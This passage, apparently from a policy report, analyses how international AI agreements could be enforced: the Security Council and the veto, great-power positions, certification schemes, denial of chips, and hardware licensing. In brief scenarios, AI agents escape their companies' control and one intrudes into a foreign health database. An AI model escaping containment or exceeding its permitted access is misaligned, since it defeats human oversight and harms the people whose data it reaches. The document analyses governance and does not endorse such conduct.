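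All four wanted better reporting of incidents. This is probably the easiest of these measures for governments to accept, because reporting an incident does not require accusing a state of anything. The reports would still help an agency's inspectors know where to look.

Bengio and the executives disagreed about who should be able to stop a project. Altman's test was demanding, but he described it as one for companies to apply. A licence would give the decision to a public authority, which could refuse it. Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Delangue worried instead that powerful AI would belong to a few companies and countries. He wanted more open-source tools, which would make an inspector's work harder.

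Amodei came closest to describing an IAEA for AI, since he wanted states to be able to verify one another's commitments. But in Xinhua's account, no one named a body to decide whether a state had broken a commitment, or asked the Council to punish states that did.

Bengio addressed the Council as the body responsible. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he told its members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone.

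France had prepared a legal argument that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expert knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported for Xinhua's Chinese service that Barrot asked governments to write rules together within the UN and to create a global mechanism for governing AI. They also reported that he called for stronger *baozhang jiandu*, the standard Chinese term for IAEA safeguards, though that may only be their translation of a vaguer French phrase.

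The other permanent members answered as follows:

- **Britain.** The foreign secretary said that governments must make sure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must prepare better for accidents. He thought people would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place.
- **China.** Ambassador Fu Cong called for international solidarity and for equal attention to development and security.
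- **Russia.** Its deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on the controls for itself. International dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.
- **The United States.** Kratsios said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to press pause. He also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

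The meeting was a briefing, which does not require the Council to decide anything, and neither of Xinhua's reports mentions a resolution or an agreed statement. France could arrange the discussion without American or Russian approval, but it could not have obtained a binding decision that way.

### The United States: no global rules

American officials have repeated their objection in several forums. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi in February 2026 (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He recalled with approval that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to move the international discussion "from safety to opportunity." The day before the Council's September meeting, Trump told the General Assembly, "There is no global government" (IANS, *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'*, 2026).

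The US administration opposes international AI rules mainly because it expects them to slow American companies down and believes that a technological lead will give the United States more influence over how the world uses AI than any negotiated framework would. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 added the concern that China was using international bodies to shape standards in its own interest.

The United States remains open to some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the administration was talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats. The United States also does not object in principle to Council enforcement. Six days before Kratsios spoke, it asked the Council to extend the Iran sanctions panel.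 In September 2025 Trump promised the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to use an AI verification system to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons.

The United States is willing to refer other states to the Council for breaking nuclear rules, and perhaps biological ones, but it opposes adopting international rules on AI. While that remains its policy, whether it would veto a referral for breaking such rules is hypothetical. The policy could change fairly quickly, as it did between December 2024 and September 2025, though a new administration would still have the veto.

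### China: the UN as forum

China's stated policy is much more supportive of the UN. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, supports discussions within the UN on establishing an international institution to govern AI, which no recent American text does. The initiative also calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and says that AI should always remain under human control.

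Other passages limit what such an institution could do. The Initiative says that governments and companies must respect other countries' sovereignty when they supply AI abroad, and that all countries have an equal right to develop and use the technology, whatever their size or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and disruption of the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". China had American chip controls in mind, but the wording would cover almost any group of states that tried to enforce an AI agreement by withholding chips.

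In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. It covers infrastructure, data, energy use, standards and help for developing countries, and names the UN as the main channel for governance. On safety, it calls for risk assessment, shared information about threats and emergency response. It supports the UN's scientific panel and dialogue but does not provide for inspections or include a procedure for dealing with a state that ignores the plan.

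At the same conference, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters. Chinese officials said its purposes were to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate countries' rules. Xi promoted it again that autumn at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea. Such a body could become a useful place to agree on standards, but it would make no findings of noncompliance and so would have nothing to send to the Security Council.

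China can call for a strong UN role in AI without much risk that the UN will compel it to do anything. It can usually count on support from many developing countries in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and it can veto binding resolutions in the Security Council. Its preference for the UN therefore does not show that it would accept UN enforcement.

Chinese diplomats regularly condemn sanctions that the Council has not authorised, which implies that those it has authorised are lawful. China has voted for Council sanctions, most notably against North Korea. But if only the Council may impose sanctions, China can use its veto to block any lawful sanctions against itself or a state it chooses to protect. A clause referring AI violations to the Council would therefore constrain China very little, and China might well accept one. It would have more reason to resist intrusive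 inspections, or a separate body that could punish it by majority vote.

China may be open to international AI standards. It already regulates how its own companies manage AI risks, so it would have less to fear from such standards. Its authorities published a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks, nine days before the Council met. But China's public documents leave enforcement of international standards to each state.

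### Russia: national control and consensus

In 2023, Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI. By September 2026 it was prepared to say what the rules should look like, but its conditions would leave an international agency with little to do. It wanted each state to decide on its own controls, which would leave inspectors with no common standard to judge states against. It also wanted every decision to require consensus, which would let Russia block new rules, as it has done with the Wassenaar export-control lists.

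Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was practically impossible. He said developers may keep their most advanced work secret, and the technology has both military and civilian uses, spreads quickly and can be built into many systems. This is his own assessment, not Russian policy. He was discussing a comprehensive ban, and his objection is weaker against limits on the largest training runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide.

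Russia is far behind the United States and China in AI, so an agreement could begin without it. But the Council could not enforce the agreement over Russia's objection, and Russia might be tempted to trade its vote for something unrelated.

### France and Britain: support without leverage

France and Britain are the permanent members most likely to support a referral. Neither has used its veto since 1989. France has campaigned for the permanent members to give up the veto voluntarily in cases of mass atrocities, and both countries have promised not to vote against credible Council action to prevent such crimes. Nobody has extended either commitment to AI, and an AI violation would rarely be a mass atrocity, but an AI pledge might take a similar form.

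France and Britain have not always agreed about AI. When France hosted an international summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain has generally put more effort into testing models, through its AI Security Institute, than into designing new international bodies. At the Council in September 2026, Barrot asked for a global mechanism, while the British foreign secretary spoke mainly of what governments should require from companies.

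Their votes would help to pass a resolution but could not overcome another permanent member's veto.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

While the Council discussed AI, the United States and China were also discussing it directly with each other. Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They went further at a summit in Washington in September. Two days after Kratsios warned the Council about global governance, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

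The U.S. and Chinese governments issued nearly identical sentences about AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. One difference is that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

Commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods of testing models. A week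 later, there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This broadens a November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous", and that week his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that China rents in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*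 (2026) reports that the two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

These are understandings between leaders, with no inspectors and no stated penalty. Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a human had taken part in a particular military decision. The incident channel is more practical. If one government learned that its company's agents had escaped, it could warn the other within hours, and the warning would be more believable if the two had already agreed on how to test such systems. Neither would have to admit breaking a rule, which makes the channel easier to use than a referral but also lets a government keep silent without violating anything the two have published.

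The bilateral talks may nevertheless be the most likely route to an agreement that the Council could later support. In September the two governments also said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). Earlier that month China had opposed both the referral of Iran and the extension of the sanctions panel. China evidently shares the aim but objects to the method, and the same could happen with AI.

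### How an AI referral would fare

Suppose a treaty had required governments to contain their companies' AI agents, and an agency had found the United States in violation after the intrusion into the Australian health database. The Council would first have to find, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that the intrusion at least threatened the peace. An accidental intrusion into an ally's statistics would be a weak case. Australia might not want to press it, and the United States could veto any penalty.

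A worse incident would make the first step easier, but the Council has little agreed practice to guide it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a study published two weeks before the September meeting, lists the meaning of Article 39 for AI among five gaps in the Council's preparation. The Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct can be attributed to them, while AI often involves private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe. The study also finds that the permanent members lack the consensus needed to create a Council body for AI, and it recommends making better use of existing tools, with regular briefings and more attention to AI in the Council's work on particular countries.

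The Council would be more likely to act against a private group, or a weak state without a patron, that used AI to make a biological weapon. Amodei thought every country could support a ban on using AI this way. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in 2004, is a precedent. It requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Each government writes its own laws and reports on them to a committee, which has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

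A resolution on dangerous uses of AI, similar to the 2004 resolution, would fit much of what the permanent members have said. Controls would remain national, as Russia wants, and the UN would be the forum, as China wants. The United States, which proposed the 2004 resolution, would have to accept a binding international rule but not a central regulator. The Council could pass the resolution without waiting for a treaty. The resolution would do little about the largest American and Chinese developers, because their own governments would be responsible for enforcing it.

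## Certifying states and denying chips: enforcement without the Council

Governments can restrict imports and exports without a Security Council resolution, and two kinds of proposal for AI rely on this. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body certifies how a state regulates AI, and other states restrict trade with uncertified states. Under chip supply denial, the few states that make advanced AI chips refuse to sell them to states that break the rules. Both work only if the violator needs something that other states can withhold.

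### How certification would work

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out a certification scheme in detail. They thought referral to the Security Council was too politicised, and too slow for a technology that changes so quickly. They proposed an International AI Organization instead, which would work as follows:

1. States with leading AI industries set up national regulators and help other states do the same.
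2. The organisation develops minimum standards with those regulators.
3. It checks whether each state has put the standards into law and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state. It does not certify companies.
4. Certified states refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state.
5. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.

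The standards might require each state to license AI models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National officials would inspect developers and impose any penalties, so international staff would see fewer trade secrets. A state that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but would still have to impose penalties itself.

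Once the organisation refuses or withdraws a certificate, each certified state's trade laws impose the penalties. Trager and colleagues suggest making those laws a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading with a violator would risk its own certificate. As under the snapback in the Iran deal, the states that want to avoid penalties would have to get the rules changed. But this stricter version is harder to agree on at the start. If a very large market left, others might follow until the scheme became voluntary or collapsed.

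The scheme does not settle who would vote on certificates. Trager and colleagues recognise that the permanent members' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They are unsure whether the organisation should belong to the UN or be an independent non-profit body, like the one that manages the internet's domain names. They suggest giving the states with the most advanced AI industries a greater say on its board, and list weighted voting, permanent seats and consensus as ways to give powerful states more influence. Consensus would let the United States or China block a finding against itself, but other governments could still close their own markets. In aviation, the United States already makes its own safety assessments of other countries alongside the international ones.

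A larger gap is that the scheme covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid the standards by moving a project to its defence ministry.

### The aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies

Trager and colleagues modelled the scheme on three organisations, two of which the UN's advisory body later admired. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, and regulators in other countries decide whether to bar that state's airlines. The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way. Other countries may detain a noncompliant state's ships or turn them away, and foreign ships that have called at that state's ports can also face costly inspections. The Financial Action Task Force puts states with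 weak controls on money laundering on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes banks elsewhere wary of them.

A poor audit result can lead other countries to restrict a state's airlines, as happened to Thailand. In early 2015 ICAO found serious weaknesses in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and low-cost carriers had to drop planned routes. That December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand created a new regulator and checked its airlines again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

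Such bodies can also act against a permanent member. ICAO issued a safety warning about Russia in June 2022, after Russia had re-registered leased foreign aircraft that were still registered elsewhere. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. Russia could not veto either decision, but neither hurt it much. Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, and the Task Force, which works by consensus, did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine had urged it to.

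Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that these arrangements work. The number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times more passengers. The share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Neither figure proves much about certification, since aircraft also improved and compliance on paper may not reduce money laundering. They also cite a more useful 2022 study of international treaties, which found that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

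### Whether trade law allows it

A certification scheme would discriminate between similar goods because of where they come from, which members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not do. Trager and colleagues answer that the WTO's rules allow exceptions. A state may restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, as long as the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. It may also take action it considers necessary for its essential security.

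WTO panels judge whether a measure is necessary by weighing the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI controls would probably pass this test if they followed agreed international standards and reduced the risks. Those grounds could justify a ban on models from uncertified states. Banning every product whose supply chain includes such a model would be harder to justify, since it might exclude a car because an engineer had used a chatbot from an uncertified state.

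Trade law is a weak obstacle to denying chips in practice. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a state that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. China filed a complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States has tightened them since.

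### Who controls the supply of chips

Denying chip supplies is possible because a handful of companies control the hardest steps in making AI chips. The table draws on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Step | Companies | Based in |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography: machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC, which makes almost all of them | Taiwan |
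| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC, with no rival at a comparable scale or yield | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea (the first two) and the United States |

Nuclear technology has many more suppliers than chips do. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each item nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. Belfield thinks an agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Of these, only the United States is a permanent member of the Security Council.

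Belfield's paper, written in 2024 and released in July 2025, proposes two institutions that would make access to chips depend on compliance. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and monitor developers and data centres directly, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed would mainly check national regulators. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the supplier states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed to meet the agency's safeguards. The agreement is modelled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards. A state that came back into compliance could buy chips again.

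The plan would begin with suppliers giving each advanced chip an identity number and recording its sales in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Auditors would then check the records at random and hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip. Next, engineers would add security features to the chips themselves. One would estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal, and another would disable the chip unless its licence was regularly renewed. Suppliers would refuse chips to states outside the agency only after these steps were complete.

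Belfield argues that denial would hurt even a state that had stockpiled chips, because each generation is out of date within a few years. But the state could still do a lot with its old chips in the meantime. Only the renewable licence would let suppliers switch off chips they had already sold, and it is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

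Belfield does not specify who would decide that a state had failed to comply. If the five suppliers decided, the United States could ignore a vote it lost and continue selling its own companies' chips.

### A coalition of democracies and its critics

In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a narrower group in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Ryan (2026) describes the plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute. Governments would require independent tests of powerful models and could block those that posed unacceptable risks. A coalition of democracies would coordinate its rules, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Amodei left universal membership as a long-term aspiration.

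Ryan supports the domestic half of the plan but objects that the dangers extend beyond the coalition's borders. A pathogen designed with AI could spread anywhere, and inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the democracies do not trust. States are also less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA were built for rivals as well as friends. He proposes a General Assembly process on verification and a broadly based body with authority to certify and restrict dangerous systems.

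The criticism of verification is convincing, because a coalition that excludes China has no right to inspect anything there. But the nuclear precedent is less one-sided than Ryan suggests. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and to whom, and it has operated alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty ever since. A coalition could control chips in the same way while a wider body carried out inspections, but Ryan does not explain how that body would restrict a system that a major power wanted to keep.

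Belfield anticipates a similar complaint about fairness. States left without chips, particularly large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent the agreement as others have resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield replies that American export controls already cut some countries off completely, whereas the agreement would give them a way to regain access. The agency would also have to share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier AI seats on the board of their proposed organisation and help those states meet its standards.

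These replies depend on suppliers selling chips to certified states. Trager and colleagues concede in a footnote that a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for access to chips, because exporters would still consider other factors. A state could therefore meet every safety standard and still be refused chips because of its alliances, which would leave it with much less reason to comply.

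### What export controls have shown

US controls on chip exports, in force since October 2022, are the closest existing measure to denying chip supply. They show how hard it is to keep chips from a determined buyer, although they were not written to enforce an AI agreement. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small, but that no longer holds if Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power.

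Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Singapore-based Megaspeed sells them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether chips later left the country.

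On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close these routes. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify who is using their chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because the department considers diversion more likely there. Sellers and data centres must also find out whether their customers have hidden owners in the restricted countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

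The rule is based on where a chip might end up and who might use it. It does not consider how well the buyer's government regulates AI, so none of the five countries could avoid the extra licences by adopting better safety laws. To use export controls to enforce an AI agreement, Washington would have to add a test of AI regulation and sell chips to states that passed it.

Export controls also depend on the politics of the day. According to the Associated Press, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the new rule but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The prospect of a trade war can have much the same effect on an American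 export rule as a veto, even though no foreign government has one.

### What inspectors would miss

Someone has to detect a violation before anyone can deny chips to the violator. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this problem into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

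If the compute threshold fell, inspectors could still watch each known chip, and a few factories would still produce nearly all the new ones, but hidden data centres become harder to recognise as they shrink. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's standard AI processor of 2023, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. At 1,000 chips, the coolers resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

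These sizes can be roughly compared with the compute thresholds in the proposals. An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its top speed performs some 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a thousand of them would perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days.

| Size of training run (operations) | H100s needed to finish in a month | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 1,000 | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | Harder still |
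| 10^25 | about 10,000 | Mostly detectable | Might escape detection |
| 10^26 | about 100,000 | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but inspectors could not rule it out |

The licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 falls in the first row, where detection from outside is least reliable. Belfield's paper mostly uses 10^26, which is much easier to police today but would miss dangerous models if developers learned to train them with less compute. One of the draft treaties against superintelligence would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s.

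Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million frontier chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of public records. That would be enough for several large secret clusters. They caution that their figure for the smallest detectable site rests on a single analysis of satellite images, and that intelligence agencies may do better. If suppliers tracked every new chip, inspectors would only have to find hidden chips once, when the agreement began. This is a good reason to start a registry early, even if governments cannot yet agree on penalties.

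### If the violator imports its chips

If a state in the Gulf bought 100,000 advanced chips and used them for a prohibited training run, the suppliers could stop further sales the same week without a Security Council vote. But the chips already in the country would keep working, and the run could finish within a month. Denying the state more chips would then punish it only by keeping it from the next generation of AI. Denial works best as a threat against a government that wants to keep developing AI for years.

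Losing a certificate would put less pressure on a state than being denied chips, because few chip importers sell much AI abroad. Most of that pressure would come from restrictions on other goods made with uncertified AI, which are the part of the scheme most open to challenge under trade law.

A permanent member could still protect such a state by supplying it with chips. China seems to have few to spare while its own companies rely on smuggled ones. The United States could easily supply an ally, and its chip companies would lobby for permission to sell. Denying chips would therefore probably work against a friend of China, but it would work against a friend of the United States only if Washington chose to enforce the denial.

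### If the violator is China

Chip controls have affected China more than any other state, but the United States has already carried out much of the threat to withhold chips. A government that cannot legally buy the best chips loses little if suppliers keep refusing to sell them. To gain new influence over China, suppliers would have to offer it chips in return for inspections and be ready to stop selling them. Belfield doubts that China would join an agency led by American allies, partly because it objects to the existing controls and partly because those allies fear espionage.

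China also has enough chips for a serious violation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that it owns the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, not counting smuggled chips. By the calculation above, less than a tenth of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

Chinese factories add to that stock, though they have not replaced foreign suppliers. By 2022 the chipmaker SMIC was producing fairly advanced processors without extreme ultraviolet machines, and Huawei designs AI chips for Chinese developers. Belfield judged in 2024 that China was years if not decades from full independence. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain will probably stay concentrated for the next few years, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which suppliers can exploit that concentration is getting shorter. Some members of the US Congress want to compel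 the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests they see a gap in the controls on equipment as well as chips.

Trade restrictions would have more force if certified states also refused Chinese goods made with uncertified AI, since China exports so much. However, importers would have to work out which products were affected, and the ban would be expensive for them. China could also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and weapons need, and suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce. Chinese developers also publish many of their models for free, and customs officers cannot stop people from downloading them.

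### If the violator is the United States

American companies design most advanced AI chips but depend on Taiwan to make them, on South Korea for most of the memory and on the Netherlands for the lithography machines. In theory, those three could cut off the United States. Belfield considers a related possibility, that allies shut out of an American AI project would withhold their resources and build a rival one. This would slow the American project, but Belfield doubts that the allies would do it, because the East Asian suppliers rely on the United States for defence against China.

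Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American design software and manufacturing equipment, so the United States could respond to an embargo with one of its own. American companies already own most of the world's AI chips, so an embargo on new chips would take a year or more to affect a laboratory that was training a forbidden model now.

Import restrictions are a more realistic threat. A single country would rarely accept losing the best models and facing the American tariffs that would probably follow, but the European Union, Japan and India together could cut off a large part of American developers' foreign sales. Companies in those markets would want substitutes first, and many of the available ones are Chinese. If China had also lost its certificate, the certified states would have only the models they could build themselves.

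## Later treaty proposals: which keep a referral clause and which leave enforcement open

Besides penalties such as certification and chip denial, a treaty has to define a violation, name someone to judge it and set the order in which penalties follow. Proposals since 2024 handle the last step of the IAEA's procedure, referral to the Security Council, in three ways. Some copy the referral without discussing the veto, some add penalties that could still work if the referral failed, and others leave enforcement for governments to negotiate later.

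In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, copies the Security Council referral clause and adds other penalties, but does not discuss the veto. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes referral in the nuclear and chemical treaties but relies on different penalties for AI. The outlines in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) leave most of the enforcement question open.

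| Proposal | What triggers a response | Who decides | Steps | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Open-Weight Paradox* | Unexplained computing, a missing report, a credible complaint or a very large training run | A multilateral body with no stated voting rule | Correction, suspended certificate, referral | The model for the referral |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A training run above the limit, or undeclared chips or equipment | National regulators or an oversight body, depending on the measure | Different for each measure | Part of the nuclear and chemical precedents |
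| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A state allows a system of unacceptable risk or ignores common standards | The protocol's own council | Recommendations from an agency and an adjudicator, then a council decision | No role |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes judge a model's risk unacceptable | The institutes judge the model, but nobody judges the state | A pause in development | No role |

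### A referral with other penalties behind it

Gomes wants people to be able to download AI models freely, with governments controlling the chips instead. Chips would produce signed records of how much training they had done, and an international body would compare these with what developers had declared. Any of the triggers in the table would lead to closer scrutiny. If the body then found noncompliance, it would respond in stages:

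1. The violator must correct the problem under closer monitoring.
2. If the violation continues, the body suspends the violator's certificate, which restricts its connections to other certified computing infrastructure.
3. If violations are serious or repeated, the body refers the case to a "multilateral enforcement body".

Gomes models the third step on the IAEA Board's reports to the Security Council and General Assembly, but does not name the body that would receive the AI cases. If the Security Council received them, a permanent member could veto any sanctions. The outcome in a new body would depend on its voting rule, which Gomes does not specify.

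The penalties Gomes adds, export controls and the loss of shared computing power, avoid this problem because participating states could impose them without the enforcement body's permission. He points out that the IAEA does not control nuclear exports either; supplier states do. But he does not discuss what happens if a referral fails, and his extra penalties would do little to the United States, which has a large stock of chips of its own.

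### Who must agree before a chip stops working

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop training runs above a compute threshold. They give 10^25 operations as an example of an initial threshold, which an expert panel would revise as developers learned to achieve more with less compute.

One of their controls, offline licensing, would change the effect of a veto. Each chip would have a budget of operations, after which it would stop or slow down until an authority issued a new licence. The licence could arrive on a physical device if the chip was not online. The authority could stop a violator by not renewing its licences, so, as with the Iran snapback, the penalty would take effect unless someone acted to prevent it. If the authority's members had vetoes, they could use them to block renewals but not to keep a violator's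 chips running.

Gomes would partly reverse this. Under his scheme, chips lose some capability if their operators miss a scheduled compliance check, so inaction leads to a penalty there too. But several parties would have to approve revoking a licence, slowing chips down remotely or disabling them outside a permitted area. If all of them had to agree, any one could protect a violator by refusing, just as a permanent member can in the Security Council. Gomes also wants the rules to expire unless members renew them. Russia and China showed the risk of such expiry in September 2026, when they vetoed the renewal of the Iran sanctions panel.

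His reasons are serious, though. A government with sole control of the off-switch could use it against commercial rivals, critics or countries it disliked, and states would not buy the chips if they feared this. Treaty drafters could probably address much of this concern by requiring a large majority instead of unanimity and excluding the accused state from the vote.

Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open whether a national regulator or a treaty body would issue the licences. If an American regulator licensed chips in the United States, the US government could keep renewing licences for a company it wanted to protect. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version that runs on existing chips could be ready after less than a year of research, but a well-funded attacker could tamper with it. A more secure version would take several years. Developers might also forge licences or split one large run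 into many small ones. A government that decided to break the treaty would be among the attackers best able to do any of this.

The proposal's other penalties vary with the violation. A company that hid transfers of chipmaking equipment could lose access to important components and face export controls and international sanctions. A chipmaker that exceeded its production quota could lose its licence. The proposal concedes that the international body tracking finished chips might have no formal authority over states. The plan would rely instead on the suppliers of lithography machines and design software, so it has the same limits as chip denial.

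The Security Council has one small role in the plan for AI. Cloud companies might have to check their customers against the Council's sanctions list. Council committees generally add names to such lists by consensus, so a permanent member could keep its own developers off them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues treat referral to the Council as part of what makes enforcement of the nuclear and chemical treaties collective. They acknowledge that enforcement has been weak against "powerful actors", citing North Korea, but do not mention the veto. North Korea is a poor example of a powerful actor, since it is a small economy that Russia and China protect. Whether a state is powerful or protected affects the remedy, because heavier penalties would not help if a permanent member could stop the Council from imposing them.

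The paper leaves the politics unsettled because it is meant to show what a pause on AI would require technically, as a complement to other researchers' work on the diplomacy. It does not assume that governments are willing to pause AI or that the necessary institutions exist.

### A framework convention with its own council

Cass-Beggs and colleagues, at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, would have governments make an agreement in two stages. States would first sign a framework convention that set out goals and principles and created a regular conference of members. They would then negotiate protocols with specific duties, starting with one on AI safety. That protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to global public safety:

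- **Negligible risk:** no common rules would apply.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users would need a licence that met international standards.
- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory could build and run the system.
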